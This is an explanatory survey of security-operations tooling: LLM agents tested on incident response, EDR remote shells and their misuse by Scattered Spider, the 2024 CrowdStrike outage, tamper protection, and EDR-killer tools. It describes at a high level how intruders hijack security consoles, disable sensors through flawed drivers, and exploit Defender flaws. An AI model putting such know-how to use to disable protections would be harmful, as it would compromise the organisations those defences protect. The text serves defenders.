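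The researchers ran 18 trials of one attack modelled on the DarkSide ransomware group. In 13 trials the agent blocked the attacker's connection and contained the attack 26 to 76 seconds after the first prompt. In four trials the model's final answer lacked a valid report, and in one the model concluded it couldn't confirm malware. In each of these five trials the attack infected seven computers and stole four files.

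In one of the four trials without a valid report, the model wrote eight reports while working but did not include one in its final answer. Rejecting that answer avoids acting on conclusions the model may have abandoned, but the attack continues unless someone steps in. The choice of model also mattered. GPT-5.2 contained all six attacks it faced, while the older GPT-4o mini contained only two of six.

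Every trial contained a real attack, so the experiment can't show how often the agents would block harmless traffic. The researchers also didn't test prompt injection.

In *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026), a separate policy, rather than a language model, chooses what to check next and when to reach a verdict. The policy is trained by reinforcement learning on maps of which computers log in to which. One language model explains the result, and another checks that the evidence supports it.

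The system reached 91% precision and 87% recall on eight days of Los Alamos National Laboratory login records that include intrusions by a test team. Its median response time was 6.3 seconds, measured until a recommendation appeared on the analyst's screen, so it excludes the analyst's decision and the containment itself. Writing the explanation took 60% of that time.

The two planning systems described earlier provide less evidence about safe containment. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* reports recovery up to 23% faster than with leading general-purpose models on published incident logs. Its recovery time is the sum of the expected minutes for each step until the attack is over and services are back. The measure has no separate penalty for needless disruption, so a plan could score well even if it isolated computers unnecessarily.

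*AgentSOC* tests its scoring formula on one example, a suspicious login from a finance analyst's account. Isolating the analyst's workstation scores 0.599, and disabling the account scores 0.498. But isolation has better ratings for both effectiveness and disruption, so it would score higher however the formula weighted the two. The example therefore doesn't test how the formula balances stopping an attack against keeping the business running.

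### Why these error rates don't compare with vendors' figures

In Canale's simulation, 14 of the 16 daily actions at the 0.8 threshold responded to real attacks, a precision of 87.5%. Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are, so this figure is not directly comparable with Microsoft's 99% for Defender.

Canale's simulated company suffers about 49 attacks a day in this run, a very large number for 200 people. If it suffered one a day, with the same amount of suspicious-looking harmless activity, the software would take about 0.3 correct actions a day and still take 2 wrongful ones, so only about one action in eight would be correct. However, Canale deliberately filled the simulation with harmless activity that resembles attacks, and a real company may have less of it.

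The same problem affects the 91% precision reported by Vallabhaneni and colleagues. Canale also used the Los Alamos records, and when limited to 100 false alarms a day, his software found the test team's activity only once. The two systems differ, but they were also scored differently. Canale counted every false alarm in the raw stream of logins, whereas the 91% is the precision of verdicts on cases that the other system investigated.

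Microsoft's figure, by contrast, comes from real customers and relies on Microsoft's own classification of its detections. The rule violations in the *SOCpilot* plans measure something different, because an isolation without approval may still be the right response.

To compare Defender fairly with a language-model agent, researchers would need to run both on the same network, including during long periods with no attack, and count the attacks each one missed and the harmless computers it cut off.

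## Remote shells in endpoint detection consoles

Most of the models in these experiments could choose only from a short list of actions, and the one design that allowed scripts built them from prepared templates. EDR consoles give human operators much more freedom. Through live response, an operator can open a remote command session on a computer, look through its files and run scripts. CrowdStrike calls this feature Real Time Response, and Microsoft calls it Defender live response. Other software can use both without a human operator, and criminals have used this kind of access to attack the companies that bought it.

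### How a session works

In Defender, an analyst selects a computer in the console and presses a button to start a session. Once the session connects, a command prompt appears. Microsoft calls this a "cloud-based interactive shell" (a shell is a program that runs typed commands). The commands travel over the sensor's existing link to the security service, so the analyst doesn't need a direct network path to the computer.

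That link stays open when the sensor isolates a computer. Magnet Forensics' *How To Run Remote Triage Collections on Quarantined Endpoints* therefore recommends live response for collecting evidence from infected machines that the SOC has isolated. But an intruder who has taken over the console can also run commands on every isolated computer, so isolation does little to stop them. Containing the intruder's account in Defender may not be enough either, because the account stays valid at the identity provider, so the SOC has to remove the intruder's access to the console itself.

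*CrowdStrike RTR Optimization*, from the training company Cybrary, describes a Real Time Response session as giving "administrative shell permissions". On Windows, commands in both products most likely run under the powerful LocalSystem account, although Microsoft's instructions don't name it. If so, the operator's role in the console matters much more than their rights on the computer.

Each company divides the commands by role. CrowdStrike's *RTR Scripts* describes a read-only level, for listing files and processes and querying the registry, and an active-responder level, for changing files and managing processes. According to *RTR using Falcon Crowdstrike*, a personal blog post from 2020, active responders can also copy files off the computer and run certain custom scripts, while administrators can create their own scripts.

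Defender's advanced commands let an operator upload files, run scripts and remove threats. Its basic commands mostly display information, but they also let an operator download files of up to 3 GB. A junior analyst with only basic access can therefore still copy a customer database off a server.

Microsoft limits each tenant to 50 sessions at once and each user to five. A session closes after 30 minutes without activity. Most commands time out after 10 minutes, and scripts after 30. Pressing Ctrl+C cancels a command only in the console, and Microsoft warns that the computer may continue a change already under way, so an operator who notices a mistake partway through can't count on stopping it.

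### Settings, scripts and logs

Customers have to turn on live response in Defender's advanced settings. A separate setting, which Microsoft recommends, extends it to servers. Only administrators and users with permission to manage the portal's settings can turn on either one.

A third setting allows unsigned scripts in PowerShell, the Windows scripting language, which Defender otherwise rejects. A digital signature shows who published a script and that nobody has altered it since. Microsoft warns that allowing unsigned scripts may increase exposure to threats. The signature check covers only PowerShell, so it doesn't restrict the Bash scripts that operators run on Macs and Linux computers.

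Before running any script, an operator has to put it in the library, a store of files shared across the tenant. Uploading a script from within a session requires permission to manage security settings, but according to the same instructions, uploading it from the library's management page doesn't. An administrator who withholds that permission may underestimate how many people can add scripts.

Defender records who opened each session, when it started, how long it lasted, and every command and its output. CrowdStrike's logs record the operator, the computer, the length of the session and any files retrieved, according to Cybrary. These records are useful to investigators, but someone has to look at them in time. Sessions that an analyst starts from a computer's page in Defender don't appear in MachineActions, an interface that other software uses to retrieve response actions, so a SOC that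 relies on MachineActions for monitoring would miss those sessions.

### Why a script is harder to approve than isolation

Isolation always does roughly the same thing and is normally easy to reverse, so an analyst knows what they are approving. A script, however, can do anything the operating system permits, which under an administrative account is nearly everything. The console has the same action for running any script, though one might list the programs running on a computer and another might create a new administrator account or delete the company's backups.

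It is also much less certain that remote shell actions can be undone. Defender has an undo command, but it works only on Windows and restores only items that Defender has handled as threats, so it presumably wouldn't bring back files that a script deleted.

A script can also change after someone has approved it. CrowdStrike's *Real Time Response Admin* documents an operation that replaces an existing script, and Defender lets an operator overwrite a library file with a new one of the same name. If a SOC approves a script that deletes temporary files and builds a playbook that runs it by name, anyone who can replace the file can change what the playbook does without editing the playbook. Checking signatures would catch an altered PowerShell script, unless the person making the change can also sign scripts or allow unsigned ones.

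Some companies keep their scripts outside the console. CrowdStrike's *rtr_script* explains how to manage them with Terraform, a tool that applies settings from files. This can make changes easier to review, because each one is an edit to a file. But people with access to those files may be able to change what runs on the company's computers without holding any operator role in the console.

### Scattered Spider in its victims' consoles

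The best-documented misuse of these consoles involves Scattered Spider, a group of English-speaking criminals who extort victims by stealing data and deploying ransomware. Microsoft calls the group Octo Tempest, and the security company Mandiant calls it UNC3944. Its members commonly phone a company's help desk, impersonate an employee, and persuade staff to reset that employee's password and second login factor. They often already have personal details that help them pass the identity checks.

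In October 2023, Microsoft reported that the group was taking over the accounts of victims' security staff. The group used the victims' EDR and device-management tools to weaken protections, install remote-access software, steal sensitive files and run malicious programs. It also set up rules in the staff's mailboxes to delete emails from security vendors, so that nobody would see warnings about the changes.

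To do this, the group needed an account with the right role, not a flaw in the EDR software. Its commands then looked like the customer's own.

Microsoft's report doesn't describe the remote shell in any detail. CISA's *Scattered Spider*, an advisory issued with the FBI in November 2023, describes the group of that name using the remote-shell functions of EDR tools already on victims' networks to run commands and gain greater access. It doesn't name the products or give the number of cases.

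Microsoft's *Octo Tempest Ransomware & Extortion* describes one intrusion from the start. The attackers persuaded a help desk to remove a highly privileged user's second login factor and then reset the password. They searched internal documents for VPN instructions, connected to the VPN, and found credentials for the company's EDR product. They changed settings in the EDR console so that a known ransomware program could run. The product raised alerts, but the company had little visibility into the platform and didn't act on them. The attackers then used the company's device-management system to send the ransomware to all its computers.

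Microsoft includes remote shells in its general summary of the group's attacks, but its description of this intrusion mentions only the changed settings. The case is therefore good evidence that attackers with a stolen console account can disable a company's protection, but weaker evidence about live response. Microsoft says computers with Defender blocked the ransomware, while those without adequate protection did not. Defender is Microsoft's own product, and Microsoft doesn't name the EDR product whose settings the attackers changed.

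Dark Reading's *Scattered Spider Pivots to SaaS Application Attacks* relays Mandiant's June 2024 finding that the group used stolen credentials to enter applications behind single sign-on, where one login opens many services. CrowdStrike was among those applications. The article doesn't explain what the group did in the CrowdStrike console, or whether the accounts had permission to open a session. But if a company puts its EDR console behind the same login as its other applications, an attacker who compromises that login can also get into the console.

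### Evidence from 2025

The evidence for this kind of misuse is thinner after 2024. CISA and its partner agencies updated their advisory in July 2025, using FBI investigations as recent as that June. The advisory's account of how the group gains greater privileges no longer mentions EDR remote shells. In CrowdStrike's account of the group's 2025 attacks on insurers, retailers and airlines, almost all the attacks involved phone calls to help desks, but the listed techniques don't include misuse of EDR consoles.

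CrowdStrike has a commercial reason to say little about attackers using products like its own. CISA has no such reason, so the change in its advisory is better evidence that the group came to rely less on this method. The advisory says the group often changes its methods to avoid detection, so the group could return to one that worked.

Sophos' *Velociraptor incident response tool abused for remote access* describes intruders who used Velociraptor, a tool for investigating breaches, to get remote access to a network. An alert led to an investigation, and the customer isolated the affected computer before the intruders could achieve their aims. The isolation worked because the intruders didn't control the console that sent the order.

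Mandiant's *Defending Against UNC3944* (2025) treats the victim's EDR product as a tool attackers could use. It recommends limiting who can administer the product, monitoring the scripts that operators deploy through it, and allowing logins to administrative portals only from trusted locations. It also recommends keeping accounts for cloud administration consoles separate from the company's main identity system. An intruder who has taken over the main system then can't use it to sign in to the EDR console, but the company has another set of accounts to close when employees leave.

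In 2023, Microsoft advised adding specific restrictions on live response for security staff. It also recommended granting important roles only for a limited time, with a new login check each time someone activates one. An intruder who stole an analyst's session might then be able to read alerts but not open a shell.

Monitoring can provide a second safeguard. Splunk's detection rule *Windows Crowdstrike RTR Script Execution* looks for signs of Real Time Response scripts in a computer's own activity records. It would also flag legitimate scripts, so a SOC that runs them every day would have to check each alert against its planned work.

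### Workflows that open sessions without an analyst

Software can use live response through an API, usually authenticating with a secret key instead of a person's login. CrowdStrike's sample program *falcon_rtr_admin_create_and_run_script* uses such a key to create a script and run it on a chosen computer. An intruder who steals the key may not need to call the help desk, because programs don't normally have to confirm a login on a phone.

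CrowdStrike's interface can also run one administrator command on a batch of computers. A Defender analyst working by hand with five sessions open would need nearly seven hours to run a one-minute script on 2,000 computers, even without pauses. A batch command lets a SOC remove malware across a company quickly, but it spreads a faulty or malicious script just as fast.

Several companies sell or publish automation that uses these interfaces:

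- Tines' *Run a Real Time Response command in CrowdStrike* is a ready-made workflow that can read files, end processes, copy memory, upload files and run scripts.
- Cisco's *CrowdStrike Run Real Time Response Script* is a workflow step that requires administrative response permission.
- Axonius' *Microsoft Defender ATP* documents an action that runs a script from Defender's library. An administrator grants the permission to an application, so no analyst has to sign in for each run.
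- Automox has customers add scripts to the CrowdStrike console so that its deployment tool can install Automox's own software.

Companies use response scripts for routine installations as well as for stopping attacks, as the Automox example shows. This makes remote shell access harder to restrict, because switching it off would also break installations unrelated to security.

Cisco's published steps are to check the input, prepare the request, run the script and report any error. They don't include human approval, so a customer who wants it has to add it elsewhere in the workflow. Microsoft's live response instructions describe roles and settings, but they also don't mention a second person who must approve a script before it runs. Mandiant recommends requiring this kind of approval in Intune, Microsoft's device-management product.

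These examples are fixed workflows, and it's much less clear which AI agents can call live response. A CrowdStrike customer who puts a language model inside a playbook could probably let it trigger a script. The customer decides whether an analyst must approve scripts before they run, though requiring approval would be an obvious choice.

A customer could reduce the risk much as Elastic does, by giving an AI agent only a few scripts that people have written and tested, and tightly limiting how it can change the inputs. If the agent writes its own scripts, human approval is useful only when the approver can read the code and work out what it will do on that machine. An analyst can decide in seconds whether to approve isolating a laptop, but might need half an hour to review a 200-line script, and an attack could spread in that time.

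## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

The roles and approval rules on an EDR console restrict a customer's own operators and the software they connect to it, but not the vendor, which can change how every sensor behaves by publishing an update. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike published a routine update for its Falcon sensor, a small file of detection rules. The sensor's code couldn't handle one of the rules, and this crashed millions of Windows computers, many of which then couldn't restart. Channel Dive calls it the largest IT outage in history. The outage involved no attacker and no decision by an AI system.

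### Why a sensor has a kernel driver

Windows runs most programs in user mode, where each has its own memory and must go through the kernel to use anything else, such as a file or a network connection. If a program in user mode tries to read memory it can't access, Windows can end that program without stopping anything else.

A driver is software that extends the operating system, and many drivers run inside the kernel. Hardware makers write drivers to control devices such as graphics cards. Security companies write them to monitor programs from inside the kernel, which is the best place to do so because programs can do very little without going through it.

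According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), Windows notifies the company's kernel driver when a process starts or when a program writes, changes or deletes a file. The driver can then stop a malicious process or keep malware from reaching the disk. It also loads before any user-mode program during startup, so it can catch malware that tries to start first.

Drivers in the Windows kernel share its memory, so a driver that fails may already have damaged data that the rest of the system needs. Because Windows can't safely stop only the driver, it halts the whole machine and shows a blue error screen. If the faulty driver loads at every startup, the computer may crash again before anyone can log in.

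### The error in Channel File 291

CrowdStrike updates its sensors in two ways. Sensor Content, which includes the AI models that run on each computer, comes with a new version of the sensor. Rapid Response Content comes from CrowdStrike's cloud between versions, in small files called channel files. These files contain rules for recognizing suspicious behavior, which let CrowdStrike respond to a new attack technique without changing the sensor's driver.

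The faulty release changed data that CrowdStrike's driver reads from channel files, not the driver itself, although *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes it as a driver update. The difference matters because each new sensor version goes through Microsoft's certification tests with the channel files current at the time. CrowdStrike sends later channel files to the same certified driver without repeating those tests.

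The error dated from February 2024, when CrowdStrike added a new rule type to version 7.11 of the sensor for attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other. The rule type's definition had 21 fields to match against, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) instead describes the mismatch as the sensor expecting 20 fields and the update providing 21.

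The mismatch caused no trouble at first because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st and last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never needed the missing value. CrowdStrike published rules of this kind in April without problems. On July 19 it published two more rules in a new version of Channel File 291, and one of them required a specific match in the 21st field.

The next time Windows notified the driver about a named pipe, the driver tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, an error called an out-of-bounds read. Each item in the list was the memory address of some text, but the memory just past the end of the list held an unrelated number. The driver checked only that this number wasn't zero and then used it as an address. The address didn't point to valid memory, so Windows halted.

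### The checks that missed it

CrowdStrike had several chances to catch the mismatch. The tool that builds the sensor didn't compare the number of fields in the definition with the number of values in the code. All 12 automated test cases for the new rule type had a wildcard in the 21st field. A stress test of the rule type with a sample rule didn't reveal the problem either, and CrowdStrike didn't repeat the test for each later rule.

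Before each release, a program called the Content Validator checked the channel file against the definition. The definition was wrong, so the faulty file passed. The sensor also had no bounds check for these values, which would have been the last safeguard. A bounds check is a line or two of code that confirms an item exists before the sensor reads it.

These checks were much less independent than they look, because the validator relied on the same mistaken definition as the rules it was checking, and the tests used the same wildcard as the rules that had worked in April. Passing one check was therefore little evidence of whether the file would fail another.

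CrowdStrike added the bounds check on July 25 and planned to have it on all affected sensor versions by August 9. It says that an attacker couldn't have used the bug to take over a computer and that outside reviewers agreed. In its *Tech Analysis*, the company also says it protects channel files against tampering. That protection couldn't have prevented the July crash, because the harmful file came from CrowdStrike itself.

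### 78 minutes

CrowdStrike published the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* reports that the file affected every Windows computer that ran version 7.11 or later of CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor, was online during that period and received the update.

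CrowdStrike had released the file to all these computers at once, without trying it on a small group first. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that 8.5 million devices were affected, or about 109,000 for every minute the file was available. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of those machines and stopped when they crashed, 85,000 would have been affected.

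Microsoft later admitted that its estimate of 8.5 million affected machines was almost certainly too low, because it had counted crash reports that customers chose to share, according to Vumetric's *Post-CrowdStrike, Microsoft to discourage use of kernel drivers by security tools* (2024). That figure was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the damage was widespread because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that the outage grounded flights, took broadcasters off the air and cut off access to healthcare and banking.

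### Repair by hand

Withdrawing the file prevented new crashes but didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. A machine that crashes during startup may not stay on long enough to download a corrected file or run a remote command from an administrator's console.

The repair was simple. According to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*, it meant starting the computer in Safe Mode and deleting the faulty file. Safe Mode loads only essential drivers, so the sensor's driver doesn't load and can't crash the machine. But TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reports that staff had to do this by hand on each computer unless their administrators could automate it.

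Fixing 2,000 crashed computers at 15 minutes each would take a company 500 hours of work, plus travel to any in other buildings. Disk encryption could slow this further, because staff often need a separate recovery key for each computer before they can change files protected by BitLocker, the encryption built into Windows. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* covered a possible workaround.

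CrowdStrike reported that by July 29, ten days after the outage, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so most customers had probably recovered. But it includes sensors on computers that never crashed, so it doesn't show what share of the crashed computers were working again.

Estimates of the cost are less certain. Channel Dive puts the losses of Fortune 500 companies alone at more than $5 billion. CISO2CISO gives $5.4 billion in direct losses, which may come from the same estimate. The Fortune 500 figure excludes losses at public hospitals, government agencies, smaller businesses and most companies outside the United States.

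Delta Air Lines estimated its loss at $500 million and said it had no choice but to seek damages from CrowdStrike and Microsoft, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike Reveals Root Cause of Global System Outages* (2024). Delta had a reason to estimate high because it was preparing a claim, but an airline that can't run its computers for several days could easily lose a lot of money.

### Two channels of authority

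A company that uses an EDR product gives two groups of people power over its computers. Its own operators, and any service provider it hires, use the console, which normally reaches one tenant, to isolate machines or run scripts. The vendor's staff use the update channel, which reaches every customer, to change the sensors and the rules the sensors follow.

In July 2024, CrowdStrike could send a channel file to customers' computers without their approval, and customers had little say over when such files arrived. A hospital might have required two people to approve isolating any intensive care server through the console, but that rule would not have applied to channel files. A hospital that kept its computers on a sensor version several months old would still have received the file if that version was 7.11 or later.

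CrowdStrike had a good reason to send these files out quickly. In its preliminary review, CrowdStrike (2024) explains that security products routinely deliver content updates to adapt to new threats. If every customer tested each file for a week, attackers could use a new technique during that week without triggering the new rule. This particular file was less urgent because CrowdStrike had published it to gather data on possible new attack techniques.

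A bad update can also do harm without crashing anything. Rapid Response Content can change what the sensor blocks, so a rule that mistakes a common accounting program for malware could stop the program at thousands of companies at once. A customer that lets its sensors block programs automatically therefore trusts the vendor's rule writers, as well as any model or playbook it has approved.

### Staged releases and customer controls

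CrowdStrike now tests every new rule individually and releases it in stages. The rule goes first to a small group of computers (a canary group) and then to larger and larger groups. At each stage, CrowdStrike waits and looks for crashes, slow performance or a surge in false alarms, and it can withdraw the rule if it finds a problem.

Staging works best when a fault appears quickly. The July fault would have been easy to catch in a staged rollout because Windows programs use named pipes all the time. But a rule that blocks a program people use only at the end of the month could pass through every stage before anyone noticed.

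Customers can also choose where and when they receive Rapid Response Content. A hospital might update its office laptops immediately and its intensive care servers a day later. The servers would then lack the newest rules for a day, but the hospital would have time to stop a faulty update before it reached them.

In November 2024, Microsoft announced that other vendors would also have to release all product updates in stages and monitor the effects (Microsoft, 2024). The requirement applies to members of the Microsoft Virus Initiative, its program for makers of security software. Channel Dive reports that the program has roughly 100 members.

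The same announcement introduced Quick Machine Recovery, which lets administrators repair computers remotely even when Windows can't start. CRN's *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates Includes Ability To Run Services Outside Windows* reported plans for a general release in the summer of 2025, with full control for IT administrators. The feature could save much of the work that staff had to do by hand in July 2024. It also creates another way to change many computers remotely.

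### Moving security products out of the kernel

Microsoft's most ambitious change is the Windows endpoint security platform, which lets security products do more of their work in user mode. In *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), Microsoft promised a group of security vendors a private preview in July 2025. According to Microsoft's *What's next*, the platform became generally available on Windows 11 on November 17, 2026.

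With the platform, Windows handles the interaction with the kernel, and the security product runs as an ordinary program. The product receives notice of relevant events and can have Windows block them. The first release covers files, processes, the registry and Object Manager, the Windows component that tracks resources in use. Windows has recovery mechanisms in case a product or one of its rules causes a problem during startup.

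If the faulty code in Falcon had been running in user mode, Windows could probably have ended the sensor's process and left the computer running. The computer would have lost some protection until the sensor recovered, but an airline could have continued checking in passengers. Tony Anscombe of ESET, an antivirus company working with Microsoft on the platform, told Channel Dive that the outage's severity "would have probably been very different".

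IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* points out that a security program in user mode can still freeze, slow the computer down or apply the wrong rules. The platform also does not restrict the vendor's update channel. A faulty rule that blocks the accounting program would still block it from user mode.

Few customers could use the platform by December 2026. Microsoft listed planned releases from eight vendors, including itself. Only Bitdefender and Sophos planned to release a product before the end of the year, and Bitdefender's was its free antivirus program, which a SOC is unlikely to use. CrowdStrike and ESET planned releases for the first quarter of 2027, and Microsoft planned a preview version of Defender for the same quarter. SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI gave dates in the first half of that year.

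These products may not leave the kernel entirely. Cimpanu describes the change as a partial transition, and CrowdStrike's Alex Ionescu said the platform would "augment the kernel-level protection" that Falcon customers already have. Whether an error like the one in July 2024 could still crash a computer depends on where CrowdStrike runs the code that reads its channel files. In his statement, Ionescu didn't say whether that code will move.

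### The vendors' case for staying

Security vendors argue that moving everything to user mode would make their products worse at stopping attacks, though they don't deny that a kernel driver can crash a computer.

Timing is part of the problem. Pavel Yosifovich, an expert on Windows architecture, told Channel Dive that a kernel driver can inspect a new process and end it before it does anything. A user-mode program, he said, can detect the process only afterwards, which may be too late if the process does its damage in a fraction of a second. He spoke before the platform's release, and Microsoft now says products can use it to block events. That may answer much of his objection for the activities the platform covers, but independent tests would have to show whether it blocks them fast enough.

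A user-mode program also has a much more limited view of the whole system, according to Jeff Tang, a Windows security consultant. Microsoft's description of the first release doesn't mention network traffic, which a sensor has to block to isolate a computer, so a vendor may need other components for that. CrowdStrike wrote in its 2024 analysis that Windows still needed significant work before a robust security product could work without any kernel driver.

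Tang also warned that a user-mode product would have no more power than the malware it is meant to stop, so the malware would have a better chance of switching it off. Yosifovich added that user-mode programs get information from Windows more slowly. Anscombe worried that customers would turn protections off if their computers slowed down. Microsoft acknowledges a similar limit for drivers in general. One of its product managers, quoted in Cybernews' *Windows 11 Wi-Fi driver shift targets BSOD crashes*, said that not every driver can move to user mode, mainly for performance reasons.

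These arguments are reasonable, but the vendors making them also have decades of kernel code that would be expensive to replace. Microsoft has a commercial interest too, because it sells Defender in competition with the companies whose kernel access it wants to reduce. The head of one IT services firm told CRN that if Microsoft's tools were powerful enough, he could see less need for other companies' EDR products. Cimpanu reports that Microsoft involved its competitors in the design to avoid accusations of favoring Defender.

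Anscombe expects some security software to stay in the kernel and some to move out, perhaps within the same product. Even this partial move would be an improvement if vendors moved out the parts they update most often, such as the code that reads new detection rules, and left a small, rarely changed driver in the kernel.

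## Tamper protection in endpoint security software

Tamper protection stops users, administrators and intruders from disabling or removing an endpoint security sensor. Vendors add it because malware that can switch off the sensor doesn't need to evade it. The protection has to cover administrators because an intruder who steals an administrator's password gains the same rights on the computer, and the sensor usually can't distinguish between the two.

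MITRE's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026) lists more than 100 criminal groups, malicious programs and attacks that interfered with security tools or could have done so. Some only tampered with logs, and others tried to disable tools but may have failed. The intruders in the SolarWinds espionage campaign disabled services belonging to security monitoring products. The REvil ransomware can connect to a victim's Symantec server and disable it, attacking the central system rather than each computer.

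### What Defender locks

On Windows, Defender resists attempts to end its processes, stop its services, edit its registry settings or alter its files, according to Microsoft. Microsoft's *Protect security settings with tamper protection* also lists settings that Defender keeps at safe values. Real-time scanning, behavior monitoring and cloud protection stay on, and Defender keeps receiving new malware definitions, the data it uses to recognize malicious files. Automatic action on detected threats also stays on, so a local administrator can't turn it off on one computer, even if Defender keeps removing a program the company needs.

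All of this is on by default for business customers. On Macs, tamper protection also blocks unauthorized removal of Defender, according to Microsoft's *Protect macOS security settings with tamper protection*. Like CrowdStrike's Falcon, Defender also includes kernel drivers, which are harder for malware to switch off than ordinary programs (Microsoft, 2026).

Microsoft warns that management tools may report that a change succeeded when tamper protection has blocked it. An administrator who tries to turn off scanning to speed up a slow database server might close the ticket while the scanning continues. Defender also ignores changes to protected settings made through Group Policy, the route that the attacker at the educational institution tried in March 2026.

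The weakest part is probably exclusions, the lists of files and folders that Defender doesn't scan. MITRE records that the Raspberry Robin malware can exclude a computer's entire main drive, so Defender keeps running but skips most of the files that matter. Tamper protection locks exclusions only if the company manages the computer through either Intune or Configuration Manager, a similar Microsoft product, but not both. Many companies use the two together, so the lock doesn't apply to them.

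Even a failed attempt to stop a sensor is useful to the SOC, because few people other than intruders try it. Defender raises an alert for each attempt it detects, and one of its alert types covers tampering on several computers at once.

### Tools built to disable EDR

Criminals now have many programs, known as EDR killers, for disabling sensors before they encrypt files. ESET's 2026 research covered almost 90 of them in active use. According to MS-ISAC (2026), a security information-sharing body for US state and local governments, ESET found that 54 of these exploit flawed drivers. The drivers are legitimate and validly signed, but their flaws give an attacker access to the kernel, where tamper protection is much less effective. One tool used with the Qilin ransomware contains a list of more than 300 driver names from major vendors' EDR products.

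ESET sells security software, so it has an interest in making the threat look serious, but other researchers can check a count of tools fairly easily. The count doesn't measure how often the tools work. A program that disables one old sensor version counts the same as one that disables most current products.

The 54 tools exploit only 35 drivers, so blocking one driver can stop several tools. Microsoft publishes a blocklist of flawed drivers but typically updates it only once or twice a year. The blocklist has been on by default since the 2022 update to Windows 11, though it works only if one of three other Windows protections is active. A separate Defender rule covers newly exploited drivers sooner, and customers can write their own policy. Each of these has to be in place before the attacker tries to load the driver.

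Blocking drivers does not stop EDR killers that don't use them. Help Net Security's *EDR killers are now standard equipment in ransomware attacks* describes a smaller but growing group that suspends the sensor or interferes with its communications without touching the kernel. The simplest tools use only administrative commands built into the operating system. ESET also saw signs that AI had helped write some recent tools, though no forensic marker can prove this.

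If a sensor can't reach the security service, Defender can't automatically send it the command to isolate the computer. MITRE advises organizations to check periodically that every computer that should have a sensor is still reporting to the console.

### Who can overrule the sensor

According to Microsoft's *Prevent changes to security settings with Tamper Protection*, an administrator on a home PC can change the protected settings in the Windows Security app, but other programs can't. When a company uses Defender for Endpoint, its security team controls these settings instead of individual users.

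Microsoft is rather cautious about whether a company's local administrators can change tamper protection. It says the feature "in general" helps prevent users from changing security settings on their computers, then recommends driver-blocking rules to keep malware out of the kernel. The caution makes sense, because an administrator who can load a flawed driver may be able to get around tamper protection.

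Members of the security team with a suitable role in the console, such as Security Administrator, can switch tamper protection on or off across the whole tenant. But a policy in Intune or Configuration Manager can override the console setting, for example by exempting certain computers. On Macs, a policy from a device-management system overrides the console and local settings.

A company may have two groups of people who can remove tamper protection, and it has to secure both groups' accounts. If it lets only five people administer the Defender console but lets thirty edit Intune policies, an attacker could still remove the protection by taking over any one of the thirty accounts.

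An intruder with one of these accounts can switch off tamper protection and then disable Defender, but leaving it on may be more useful to them. If the intruder is running scripts through live response, tamper protection hinders a local administrator who tries to stop the sensor that receives the scripts. The sensor treats the intruder's commands as legitimate and the administrator's attempt to stop it as an attack, which would normally be correct.

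### Regaining control of a computer

How an owner recovers a computer depends mainly on which controls still work. If the console works and only the sensor is causing trouble, Microsoft recommends troubleshooting mode, which temporarily lifts tamper protection on one device. When the mode ends, the protected settings return to their configured values. The device is briefly less protected, and the mode won't fix a problem that needs a permanent change.

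If the company has lost access to the Defender console but still controls Intune, it can use an Intune policy to exempt its computers from tamper protection. Local administrators can then change Defender's settings, but so can any intruder with administrator rights. The company may also lose access to both systems at once, because many organizations put them behind the same login. Mandiant's advice to keep separate accounts for cloud consoles would help, provided someone has tested those accounts before the emergency.

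Removing a computer from Defender for Endpoint, which Microsoft calls off-boarding, ends the company's central control over it. Microsoft explains that tamper protection is then on, because that is the default for unmanaged computers. A local administrator can presumably then switch it off in the Windows Security app, as on a home PC. After off-boarding, the SOC can no longer see the computer or use the console to isolate it. Off-boarding also helps only if the owner, who has lost access to the console, can do it without the console.

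Microsoft warns that temporarily disabling tamper protection across the company doesn't work on devices that are offline at the time, so a laptop that has lost its connection keeps its old settings. Someone has to restore the connection or work on the laptop in person. A computer that Defender has isolated can still receive the change over its link to the security service.

An intruder who controls the management console can use its link to the company's computers to send them orders. Disconnecting a computer from every network blocks new orders, but the computer can then do little useful work, and it keeps whatever settings the intruder left. The lasting fix is to remove the intruder's access at the identity provider and restore the company's own administrators. If the intruder has also taken over the identity provider, the company may need its emergency accounts or help from the vendor,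 whose response time it can't control.

The last resort is to erase the disk and reinstall the operating system, which removes the sensor along with any files that aren't backed up. At two hours per computer, a company with 2,000 computers would need 4,000 hours, or ten people working full-time for ten weeks. The company has to recover its accounts first, because if the rebuilt computers enroll in a management system that the intruder still controls, the sensor could return under the same hostile console.

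### BlueHammer, RedSun and UnDefend

A sensor that administrators can't easily stop is an attractive target because it has more privileges than they do. In April 2026, a researcher using the name Nightmare Eclipse, angry at how Microsoft handled vulnerability reports, published working exploits for three flaws in Defender.

BlueHammer and RedSun let someone with an ordinary account on a computer gain the privileges of LocalSystem, the account under which Defender does much of its work. Both exploit the way Defender handles suspicious files. BlueHammer makes Defender expose the computer's stored password data, and RedSun makes it place the attacker's program in a protected Windows folder. An attacker with an employee's stolen login could use either one to take full control of that employee's computer, though neither provides a way into a network from outside.

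UnDefend prevents Defender from loading new malware definitions. An ordinary user can run it, and it gives them no extra privileges. Tamper protection guarantees that definition updates stay switched on, but UnDefend stops the updates from working without changing that setting. Microsoft typically releases definitions three times a day, so an affected computer would miss about 21 releases in a week.

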